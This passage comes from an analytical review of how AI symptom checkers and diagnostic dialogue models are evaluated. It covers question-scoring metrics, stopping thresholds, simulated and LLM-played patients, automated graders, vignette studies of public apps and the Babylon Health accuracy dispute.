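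However, the score gives no credit for a question that rules out another disease. If a patient has a cold, asking about breathlessness is a sensible check for pneumonia, but the question counts as irrelevant unless breathlessness is listed as a symptom of colds. A system can therefore score well by asking only about the disease it already suspects, which is the kind of one-sided questioning that *MTDiag* tries to measure.

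The factor $C$ is meant to penalise interviews that are too short or too long, but it treats the original dialogue's length as ideal. If the original doctor used eight sentences and a system needs four, $C$ is 0.5. Even if all three of the system's questions were relevant, $S$ would be 0.375 and the case would fail. Some of DialoGPT's failures may therefore have been reasonable interviews, and the published score can't be used to distinguish them from lucky guesses.

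### When should a system stop asking?

The two older systems that Yuan and Yu rebuilt both failed on MedlinePlus. INS-DS stopped after an average of 1.3 questions, while REFUEL asked all 15 and never gave a diagnosis. The original versions might have performed better.

INS-DS, which has the same lead author as Lin and colleagues' simulator, stops asking questions when it predicts that no answer to the next one would change its diagnosis. But no answer to a poor question will change the diagnosis, so a system that is bad at choosing questions will also stop too soon. This may have happened here, since INS-DS's questions uncovered almost no symptoms.

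The rule can fail even when the next question is a good one. In the earlier example with three diseases, a patient without a fever has a 92% chance of a cold and a 3% chance of pneumonia. If the system asks about breathlessness and the patient says yes, the chance of pneumonia rises to 32%, but a cold is still more likely at 61%. The leading diagnosis is the same whatever the patient answers, so a system following the rule would skip the question. Asking it wouldn't raise top-1 accuracy, but a 32% chance of pneumonia should change the advice.

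Finding more symptoms doesn't always lead to more correct diagnoses. On 400 SymCat diseases, REFUEL uncovered more symptoms per question than Yuan and Yu's agent (0.145 compared with 0.092) but diagnosed far fewer patients correctly. Yuan and Yu suggest that when one program both asks the questions and makes the diagnosis, it learns to pursue the rewards for finding symptoms, which are easier to get because a patient has many symptoms and only one disease.

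They also compared fixed entropy thresholds with the separate ones that their own agent learns for each disease.

| Stopping threshold | Questions (SymCat, 200 diseases) | Accuracy | Questions (MedlinePlus) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 30.9% | 0.67 | 77.2% |
| 1 | 6.23 | 64.1% | 1.49 | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 10.77 | 71.7% | 3.31 | 95.7% |
| 0.01 | 11.55 | 69.7% | 7.34 | 88.5% |
| Learned for each disease | 8.98 | 68.8% | 3.41 | 96.2% |

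On SymCat, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds five questions, each of which raises accuracy by nearly seven points. The next four or five questions add less than two points each. With the strictest threshold, the agent asks even more questions and its accuracy falls, most sharply on MedlinePlus. More answers can't make an ideal diagnostician less accurate, so the drop probably comes from the agent's training, or from interviews that reached the 15-question limit before the agent was sure enough.

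The learned thresholds are slightly better than any fixed one on MedlinePlus. On SymCat, they lower accuracy by about three points compared with a fixed threshold of 0.1, but reduce the number of questions by nearly two per patient. Whether asking fewer questions justifies the lower accuracy depends on how much a question bothers the patient and how much harm a mistake does, and the agent has no information about either.

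Any rule of this kind also relies on good calibration. Lin and colleagues checked theirs by comparing accuracy over all interviews with accuracy in those where the agent reached its confidence threshold. On unfamiliar Muzhi patients, the agent that imagines missing answers was right in 78% of all interviews and 91% of those that reached the threshold. The version that doesn't imagine them scored 70% and 72%, so its confidence was almost no guide to whether its diagnosis was right.

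A system whose confidence is informative could refer the remaining patients to a doctor, but there may be many of them. For overall accuracy to be 78%, at least one in seven interviews must have ended below the threshold, or nearly a third if the agent was right in half of those. The 91% also comes from simulated patients whose missing answers depend on the true disease, which probably makes the agent's confidence look more trustworthy than it would be with real patients.

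### Language models and the questions they must ask

Early language models tended to give a diagnosis after asking few or no questions. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (2024), GPT-4 asked an average of less than one question per case, even though it was free to ask more. Models asked more questions in later tests that explicitly instructed them to interview the patient. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which set a limit of ten rounds, GPT-4o asked an average of 9.6 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked 6.7.

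A system can ask many questions and still miss the important ones. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases and specified what a proper assessment of each one would include. The median case requires the model to ask about four topics and use five tools, for example to check vital signs, order a scan or make a referral. Another language model plays the patient. To pass, the model being tested must name the right disease, raise every required topic, use every required tool and get the details of certain actions right.

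| Model | Correct diagnosis | Required topics raised (average) | All required tools used | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 76.5% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4% | 78.3% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 87.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict pass rate of the 31 models. The average model diagnosed 73.6% of cases correctly and passed 13.4%.

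The 29% figure understates how often Claude asked the right questions, because most of the shortfall comes from the tools. The scoring program checks whether each required tool's name appears in the log, not whether the result was useful. A symptom checker that someone uses at home can't order a scan, so the required topics are the more relevant part of the test for it.

The 90% for those topics is an average, so individual interviews can still be incomplete. If a model raises each of four topics with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it raises all four in only 66% of cases (0.9⁴). About a third of its interviews would then leave out something that a clinician considered essential. The score can also be too strict, since a topic counts only if the model asks about it explicitly. If the patient mentions unprompted that there is no family history of heart disease, a model that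 sensibly doesn't ask again gets no credit for that topic.

The strict pass rate also depends on the step limit. In a smaller test on 50 cases, raising the limit from 32 steps to 45 increased Grok 4.7's pass rate from 22% to 50%, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. With no limit, the pass rate was 30%. The model used the extra steps mostly to complete the required tool calls, and the lower pass rate without a limit suggests that results vary a good deal between repeated runs.

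DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the opposite problem from GPT-5.3-Codex. It raised nearly as many of the required topics as Claude but diagnosed only 29.4% of patients correctly. When given a written summary of the patient's history instead of a conversation, it diagnosed 63.9% correctly. It may have trouble keeping track of a long conversation or finishing within the limit, but it evidently didn't fail for lack of suitable questions.

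KlinikeBench records a model's confidence in its diagnosis but doesn't score that confidence. Fang and colleagues describe a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, that two models passed. GPT-6 Astra gave a specific diagnosis with low confidence. Qwen3-4B, a small model, produced garbled sentences and then gave a broad diagnosis with high confidence when it ran out of steps. One case can't establish how well either model is calibrated, but it does show that we can't tell from even a strict pass whether a user should trust the stated confidence.

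Another way to decide which questions count is to use medical guidelines. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft more than 60,000 scoring items for 5,200 artificial patients, about 12 per patient, and clinical experts reviewed the items. The drafts are based on guidelines and have to cover red flags, which are symptoms of a severe or urgent illness. A system can therefore earn credit for checking for a dangerous disease that the patient doesn't have. The *MDDial* score gives no credit for such questions.

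### Does better questioning improve the diagnosis?

One could object that patients want the right diagnosis and don't care how the system found it. Experienced doctors often recognise an illness after a few questions, and long interviews tire people. There is also no single correct list of questions. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) score models on how much of a patient's recorded evidence they uncover, but acknowledge that different sets of findings can justify the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which findings are necessary.

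Some of their results support the objection. They tested ten models on 1,000 cases from five sources, with up to 16 turns to question the patient or request test results. On cases adapted from medical exams, GPT-5 uncovered only 31% of the evidence but diagnosed 78% of the cases correctly. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B uncovered 44% but diagnosed only 43% correctly.

But asking few questions worked less well for GPT-5 on rare diseases. When given all the evidence, GPT-5 diagnosed 97.5% of the exam cases and 75% of the rare ones. When it had to gather the evidence itself, its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on the exam cases and 38 on the rare ones. A few questions may be enough to recognise a typical illness, so a test made up of typical illnesses will make brief questioning look safer than it is. Checking only the final diagnosis would be enough if the test included enough patients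 like the system's future users, but few of the tests described so far do.

To measure how much the questions contribute, Gong and colleagues had different models interview simulated patients and then always used GPT-5 to make the diagnosis. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases from the opening complaint alone, 58.4% with the answers to Qwen2.5-7B's questions, 69.2% with the answers to GPT-4o's, and 85.2% with the full patient profile. Good questions therefore made a large difference, but even GPT-4o's interviews achieved less than two-thirds of the improvement that the full profile gave.

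The amount of information collected was a poor predictor of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher coverage score than GPT-4o (0.385 compared with 0.374), but its interviews led to fewer correct diagnoses (66.2%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.288 for coverage but reached 67.2% with about three fewer questions per patient, probably because it asked about more useful things.

Long and colleagues varied both the questioning and the diagnosis. In their method, one model questions the patient, and a second makes a provisional diagnosis and lists the evidence still missing. The first model then resumes questioning. The table shows averages over all five sources.

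| Model asking | Model diagnosing | Evidence uncovered | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |

When GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, having Qwen ask the questions instead gathered more evidence and raised accuracy by nearly seven points. When Qwen made the diagnosis, a similar gain in evidence raised accuracy by only half a point. More evidence helped only when the diagnosing model could interpret it, and changing that model affected accuracy far more than changing the one that asked the questions. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two roles, because the diagnosing model also guides the questions.

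The feedback itself also seems to help. Without this method, GPT-5-mini averaged about 41% correct diagnoses and uncovered 40% of the evidence. With it, those figures rose to 51.5% and 56.4%. Given all the evidence at the start, the model would have been right in about 75% of cases, so the method closed roughly a third of that accuracy gap. On skin diseases, however, the larger Qwen2.5-72B improved by only one point in accuracy, to 44%, even though the evidence it uncovered rose from 67.5% to 80.8%.

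All of this evidence comes from simulated patients, though the randomised comparison of interview styles among Fitbit users also favoured the versions that asked questions first. It is less clear whether developers need to reward good questions directly. Fang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on successful interviews, which raised its coverage of required topics from 40% to 78% and its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%. They then trained one version further with rewards for the diagnosis alone and another with rewards for the whole assessment. After 30 steps, the version rewarded only for its diagnosis covered 77% of the topics and had a diagnostic accuracy of 44%, compared with 73% and 42% for the other. With 50 test cases, those differences could easily be due to chance.

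## How much does the result depend on who plays the patient?

In most of these test conversations, a program plays the patient, and its replies are the only evidence the system has. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews, therefore treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument. An unusually helpful or evasive patient changes the score even if the system stays the same.

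### From lookup tables to language models

The simulated patients of 2018 to 2022 mostly looked up each symptom in a table and answered "true", "false" or "not sure". For their tests on Muzhi, Xu and colleagues added random errors, with a 5% chance of garbling the symptom and a 5% chance of changing the type of answer, such as from "yes" to "no". If the two errors are independent, they affect about one answer in ten.

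Real patients' mistakes are less random. Someone who can't remember when a fever began probably won't remember when the cough began either, and someone who hides their drinking will hide it every time they're asked.

The newer kind of simulated patient is a language model with a written case and instructions to answer in character. *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra, 2024) gives typical instructions. The model should use simple language, start with the most distressing symptom, answer only what the system asks, stick to the case and never mention its script. If the patient is under 18 or over 80, it answers as someone writing on their behalf. The researchers work for August AI and were testing the company's own chatbot, which diagnosed 327 of 400 cases correctly (82%).

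A patient played by a language model can understand a question in any wording and describe a pain instead of just confirming it. Unlike a lookup table, it can also volunteer facts or make them up.

### The same case as a summary and as a conversation

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy models lose when they have to ask for the facts. Its method, CRAFT-MD, uses 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One language model plays the patient, the model under test interviews it, and another model grades the diagnosis. GPT-4 received the cases in four forms, with and without a list of four possible answers.

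| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four choices | Correct without choices |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The same conversation, rewritten as a summary | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points lower in conversation than on the written case when it had answer choices, and 22 points lower without them. The three other models in this comparison also did worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the method with neurosurgery exam questions and also found a drop.

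Rewriting the conversation as a summary recovered only about four of the 19 points, so most of the loss came from facts that never came up. GPT-4's questioning doesn't fully explain that loss. Its instructions were to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but exam cases often also include findings from a physical examination. Some cases also fit several diagnoses without the answer choices, which lowered the scores in the right-hand column.

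These are early results, and newer models score much higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7% in KlinikeBench, where it also interviewed a simulated patient, although it could order tests as well. But having to gather the evidence can still lower a model's score. GPT-5's fell by about 20 points on Long, Bao and Wei's exam-based cases.

### How can a simulated patient make the task too easy?

A language model playing the patient, if given the whole case, may answer "Anything else?" with a complete list of the remaining symptoms. It may also use the medical terms in its script, and it doesn't forget what happened last week unless instructed to. Instructions like those of Bhatt and colleagues reduce these problems but don't always prevent them. Dermatologists who reviewed 180 of Johri and colleagues' conversations found that the patient used technical language in 7% of them.

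The case itself can also give too much away, because many test cases come from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) compared different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four language models, choosing among 50 groups of diagnoses, were right 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% when given a summary in the style of current benchmarks, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary.

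Benchmark designers often filter out the name of the disease, but deleting diagnostic terms left this gap unchanged. Other words can still point to the answer. For example, "melena", the medical term for black stools, suggests bleeding in the gut. Six models that could order examinations also scored an average of 7.2 points higher with the benchmark summaries, though their ranking barely changed.

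Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The hospital database contains no notes from the first bedside conversation, so some of the extra facts may be ones any doctor would have learned by asking.

Few studies compare language-model patients directly with real ones, partly because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares them with human actors. But *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) uses real patients' words, and finds that the models' replies are too polite, structured and medically coherent, and lack the emotional swings and personal quirks of real speech.

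Most benchmarks rely on doctors' opinions of whether the patient seems realistic. Four clinical experts gave *PatientSim* (2025), which varies its patients' personality, language skills, memory and confusion, an average of 3.89 out of 4. Its patients might still be made more realistic. *Think Like a Doctor* made a version whose patients describe their symptoms more vaguely, and physicians preferred its reply in 19 of 41 dialogues and the original's in 10. That difference could be due to chance, and the physicians hardly agreed with one another, but several said that vagueness made a dialogue feel authentic.

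Checking replies one at a time can also miss that a simulated patient is too easy to interview. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the simulated patient's lines. *TeleMedBench* (2026) checks whether the facts in each reply contradict the patient's record. A simulated patient that answers every question fully and accurately would pass both checks, even though most people are much harder to interview.

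### Patients who forget, ramble or hold back

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) made its patients harder to interview by giving each one two of six barriers: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotions, rambling, reluctance to admit something embarrassing, and fixed ideas from reading online. The barriers ranged from mild to fairly severe. A patient with poor memory and limited health literacy might say "maybe last week? My chest feels bad" instead of "three days ago, Tuesday morning".

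Seven models interviewed an ideal and a difficult version of the patient in each of 300 cases, which came from DDXPlus and real emergency records. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Correct with ideal patients | Correct with difficult patients | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 49% |
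| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55% |

All seven models lost between 15 and 25 points, and the smaller ones lost the most. In 44% of the failures, rambling or emotional replies led the model towards the wrong illness. For example, a patient with pneumonia who talks about a family trip may lead the model to suspect a travel-related infection. In 38%, the model did not clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems", and in the remaining 18% it made its diagnosis too early. Better questioning could have prevented many of these errors.

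However, a simulated patient can also cause errors that no interviewer could avoid. A language model told to act confused may invent a symptom, and a symptom checker that reasons sensibly from that symptom then loses points. Mansouri and colleagues found invented symptoms in 24.2% of their simulated patient's responses when no checks were in place. They added a step that compares each medical claim with the patient's record and asks for a new reply if the record doesn't support it. This reduced the rate to 6.7%.

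A patient who withholds information tests a symptom checker fairly only if the right question can draw that information out. If the patient never reveals the decisive symptom, the checker can only guess. In *VeriSim*, a patient might first deny drinking alcohol and then admit it after sympathetic questions. *Asking the Right Questions* controls how much patients reveal more precisely, using versions of each case that reveal 100%, 80% or 50% of the relevant symptom information.

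The drop of 15 to 25 points doesn't predict the drop in real use, because the models were all older ones with public weights and every difficult patient had two barriers. Nobody knows how many users of symptom checkers have two. With only one barrier, the drop was 9.7 points.

The wording of the patient's instructions can also have a large effect. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested an automated interviewer that rates depression on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire. The interviewer put 42 to 61% of patients in the right severity band when each simulated patient worked from a real person's answers, but only 20 to 26% when the instructions just stated how severe the depression was. Almost all the patients told to be mildly, moderately or moderately severely depressed came across as more depressed than instructed, so the interviewer may have judged what it heard correctly even though its measured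 accuracy fell.

In the same study, a program that always answered "present" would have been right about 81% of individual symptoms, because these patients had most of the symptoms on the questionnaire. The interviewer's score of 96 to 98% for identifying symptoms as present or absent is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### Does it matter which model plays the patient?

Several teams have replaced the model that plays the patient and found little change in the results. *MedRoundsQA* tried three models as the patient on 100 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor, and diagnostic accuracy varied by at most two points. *ClinDEF* (2025) had 15 models interview patients played by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.946 to 0.964 (1 would mean an identical order), and the top four models kept the same order in all three.

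A ranking can be stable even if the scores are wrong. If every simulated patient is too helpful, all the systems will score too high, and their order may stay the same. The models that play the patients also resemble each other. They tend to be polite and well informed, and in these tests they probably had much the same instructions.

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians* (2025) compared language models with three physicians in the role of patients who needed a referral to the right hospital department. GPT-4o's conversations were most like the physicians'. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-Chat again made little difference. But physicians know which details matter, so they probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients would.

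*PULSE-CARE* (2026), a less reassuring audit cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that scores changed substantially with a different patient simulator. Together, these studies suggest that the instructions and the case often matter more than the choice of language model. Older systems' scores on Muzhi also changed a great deal with Lin and colleagues' new simulated patient.

### The model that grades the answers

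A language model often grades the answers too, because the same diagnosis can have many names. The grader in Johri and colleagues' test receives two disease names and says whether they are equivalent. It agreed with medical experts 93% of the time. That is fairly high, but the effect on a score depends on which way the errors go:

$$\text{measured accuracy}=s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the true accuracy, $s$ is the share of correct diagnoses that the grader accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Suppose $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 8%. A weak model with a true accuracy of 25% then scores about 30%, and a strong one at 90% scores about 86%. The grader correctly judges about 93% of the weak model's answers and 95% of the strong one's, but the measured gap between the models is 57 points instead of the true 65.

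The score also depends on what counts as a match. Bhatt and colleagues accept gonorrhoea when the reference diagnosis is urethritis, because gonorrhoea directly causes it. They reject chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when the reference is chronic bronchitis, because the answer is too broad. Earlier studies of symptom checkers accepted near matches like this, so the same answers would have scored higher in those studies.

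Grading a model's reasoning is harder than comparing two disease names. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compared a grading model's decisions with those of experts. On average, experts agreed with about 85% of the reasoning that the grader marked as correct, and the grader accepted about 84% of the reasoning that experts considered correct. In one case, the grader gave credit for an idea that the model under test had considered and then rejected. In another, it marked an answer down for omitting information that the experts found in the answer.

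### A current example: PatientAgentBench

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these methods. The researchers, who work at Amazon, tested ten models as health assistants that can also book appointments and request prescriptions. Each model talked with the same 1,200 simulated patients, about half of them cooperative and the rest anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused. The assistant sees the patient's medical record but has to find out the current problem by asking.

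Two language models then grade every conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, and an average of at least 3 is a pass. The test doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, and the assistants' instructions forbid definitive diagnoses. The triage score covers whether the assistant asked enough questions, understood the symptoms and recommended the right level of care.

| Model | Passed on triage | Passed on clinical safety |
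|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 56% |

All the models reliably recognised obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine, such as a repeat prescription, because they often dealt with the request without asking about symptoms.

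The patient's personality had a large effect on triage scores. GPT-5.5's average score varied by 0.79 points between personality types, more than the overall difference of 0.67 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sceptical, stoic and terse patients were the most difficult because they reveal little. The overall scores therefore depend on the mix of patient types, and the designers made most of the patients cooperative.

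To check the grading, eight clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations. On triage, the automated score was within one point of the clinicians' average in 84% of cases, whereas the clinicians were within one point of each other in only 70%. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure because it counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, even though only one of them is a pass. A grader that gave every conversation a 3 would agree with every score from 2 to 4, although the researchers included many very good and very bad conversations, where such a grader would be more likely to disagree with the clinicians.

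The automated graders were also stricter than the clinicians, by about half a point on triage and nearly a full point on clinical safety, so clinicians would probably have passed more of the conversations. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable because a strict grader is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one.

The two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second in the overall ranking. They weren't shown which model had produced each conversation, but a model may still give higher scores to answers in its own style. They may well be the best two models tested, but their narrow lead over Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of that.

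### What can simulated patients replace?

Simulated patients are most useful during development. Johri and colleagues estimate that their method takes two to three days to run 10,000 conversations, plus about 16 hours of expert review. With people, the same work would take about 500 hours of acting and 650 hours of grading. A developer can also give two versions of a system exactly the same patient, and can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

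Simulated patients can't replace real users in estimating how accurate a system will be in practice. A script, like the records in Muzhi, has no answer to a good question that its author didn't think of, whereas a person with a real rash can look at it again, press on it or send a photo. Johri and colleagues say that their simulated patient was sometimes unreliable on questions its script didn't cover, which may have led them to underestimate the models' accuracy.

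A simulated patient also has no illness to act on, so these tests can check whether the advice was sound, but not whether a worried person would understand it and go to hospital. Human actors, whom Google used to test its AMIE system, speak more naturally than a language model but also work from a script and have no medical decision of their own to make.

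## What have tests of public symptom checkers with written cases found?

Most tests of public symptom-checker apps use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. A tester reads the description, types the symptoms into the app, answers its questions and records the result. The method is quick and safe, and testers can use the same cases for every app.

### How a vignette test works

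*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) includes a vignette in which a 35-year-old man with allergic rhinitis first says he has been sneezing and has a stuffy nose. The vignette lists what he should mention in reply to an open question, such as itchy eyes, and what he should reveal only if asked directly, such as an occasional cough. Many vignettes are much shorter and don't answer most of the questions an app might ask.

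Researchers also need a reference answer for each case. Textbook cases come with a diagnosis, but someone still has to decide how urgent each one is. In the best-known study, two doctors rated the urgency separately and then discussed their disagreements. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) used national guidelines instead.

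Finally, researchers decide which answers count as a match. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues accepted another name for the disease, a broader term or a directly related disease. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, a study of real patients, six raters classified the answers as identical, plausible or different without knowing which app had produced them.

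### The 2015 study and its follow-up

Semigran, Linder and colleagues tested 23 free symptom checkers with 45 written cases in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015). A third of the cases were emergencies, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and a third needed only self-care. On average, the checkers named the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases and within their first 20 suggestions in 58%, according to a summary in I.M. Matters (2015). The best checker named the correct diagnosis first in 50% of cases and the worst in 5%. Triage advice was right 57% of the time on average.

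In a 2016 follow-up, 234 doctors listed the correct diagnosis first in 72% of the same cases. The doctors read each case description in full, but the apps had to ask for most of the information.

In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues gave the same 45 cases to 22 apps in 2020. The last three rows of the table include only apps that could recommend self-care (11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020).

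| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first, median app | 35.5% | 45.5% |
| Correct triage, median app | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Less urgent cases sent to a doctor | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care cases advised to use self-care | 46% | 46% |

Diagnosis improved, but the cases had been public for five years, so developers may have tuned their apps on them. Even when apps in the 2020 test put the right disease first, their triage advice was wrong 38% of the time.

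The fall in recognised emergencies partly reflects a different set of apps, since only eight of the triage apps were in both studies. A change in scoring could explain at most about seven of the 22 percentage points. When an app gave a separate urgency for each disease it listed, Semigran and colleagues counted the most urgent, while Schmieding and colleagues counted the one given for the first disease. Only one of the 17 apps gave separate urgencies, so the new rule could account for at most 15 of the 202 emergency results.

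The overall triage figure also depends on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of cases at each triage level, the 2015 apps in the last three rows score 61% and the 2020 apps 58%. If instead 5% of users had an emergency, 35% needed a doctor less urgently and 60% needed only self-care, the 2020 apps would score higher, at 55% compared with 52%, even though they miss twice as many emergencies.

Schmieding and colleagues also compared the apps with laypeople who had judged the same cases. The median layperson correctly judged whether a case was an emergency 82% of the time. Only four of the 22 apps did better on all three measures of that decision, which were overall accuracy, spotting emergencies and ruling them out. Five apps beat the median layperson on the equivalent measures for deciding whether a case needed professional care at all, but no app did so on both decisions.

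### What the systematic reviews add

Two reviews collected the studies published up to early 2022. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers ten studies. Average accuracy ranged from 19% to 37.9% for the first-listed diagnosis and from 48.8% to 90.1% for triage.

In the vignette studies, diagnostic accuracy ranged from about 22% to 36%. The full range is wider because it includes results from patients, with 19% for 34 patients with inflammatory arthritis and 37.9% for 214 low-priority emergency department patients. The highest triage accuracy, 90.1%, is far above the next-highest, 67%, which suggests that that study used a more lenient definition of a correct answer.

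In *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies, half of which used written cases. They judged diagnostic accuracy low overall and triage suboptimal in nine of the 13 studies that measured it. They didn't combine the results into one estimate because the studies' methods differed too much.

The results for individual apps support that decision. Symptomate put the correct diagnosis first in 18% of cases in one 2020 study and 61% in another. Ada scored 48% in the first of those studies and 72% in Ceney and colleagues' test. The studies also aren't fully independent, since several reused some of Semigran and colleagues' cases.

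### Apps, language models and laypeople

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) summarises a 2025 review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel that compared the triage accuracy of apps, language models and laypeople. All three groups were moderately accurate on average, and the apps varied most. Laypeople were right 47 to 62% of the time. An app could therefore be much better or much worse than its user's own judgement, depending on the app.

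The review combined separate studies, so the three groups didn't always assess the same cases. Its language models are also long out of date. The charts in Kopka's (2026) German conference talk, *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, cover 40 apps and seven models, the best known of which are GPT-4 and Claude 2. The review therefore can't show whether current chatbots give better advice than apps.

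More recent vignette results are mixed. One symptom checker correctly triaged 91% of cases built from real triage errors, while a consumer health tool under-triaged 48% of emergencies in a study cited by Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues.

### The Babylon dispute

In June 2018 Babylon Health, a British company that provided a GP service to National Health Service patients, released the study by Razzaki and colleagues. The company said its system could diagnose as well as human doctors.

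The test used 100 vignettes of patients aged 16 or over, all with diseases that the system covered. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Each patient consulted the chatbot and up to four of seven hired doctors. Each doctor saw between 47 and 78 cases. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the system's own list of diseases, so that raters couldn't tell which answers came from the system.

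An earlier in-house test had used actors. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* reports that the chatbot triaged 90.2% of cases correctly in that test, compared with about 75% for doctors and nurses, and that the researchers suspected the actors of straying from their scripts. In 2018 the researchers used GPs instead, because they considered answers that followed the script more important than lifelike ones.

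| | Babylon | Doctors, average |
|---|---|---|
| True disease on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Average share of the listed diseases that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Triage at least as urgent as necessary | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Triage neither too urgent nor too relaxed | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| List "okay" or better, according to the main judge | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| The same, according to a first in-house GP | 52.0% | 84.0% |
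| The same, according to a second in-house GP | 53.0% | 71.1% |

In a November 2018 letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) disputed Babylon's evaluation of its own product. They commended the company for describing its system and tests in some detail, Management in Practice reported. But they concluded that the study offered no "convincing evidence" that the system could outperform doctors, and that the system might perform significantly worse, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018).

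The study's own figures justify that caution. Six of the seven doctors listed the true disease more often than Babylon did. The seventh listed it in only 64% of cases, and without that doctor the doctors' average would have been 87%. With 100 cases, Babylon's 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test was too small to show that Babylon and the doctors were equally good. All three raters also scored the doctors' lists higher on average.

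The main judge wasn't fully independent of the test. He didn't know who had produced each list, but according to the acknowledgements, he was one of the two doctors who helped write the cases. He also set the range of acceptable triage advice. When three in-house GPs set their own ranges, Babylon's advice was still safer than the doctors' on average. But under two of the three GPs' ranges, Babylon's advice was acceptable less often than the doctors' advice.

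Razzaki and colleagues had already conceded some of these points in the company's paper. They wrote that the results couldn't be read directly as real-world accuracy and called for larger studies with real patients. They also argued that the closed list may have helped the doctors, because the right answer was always on it.

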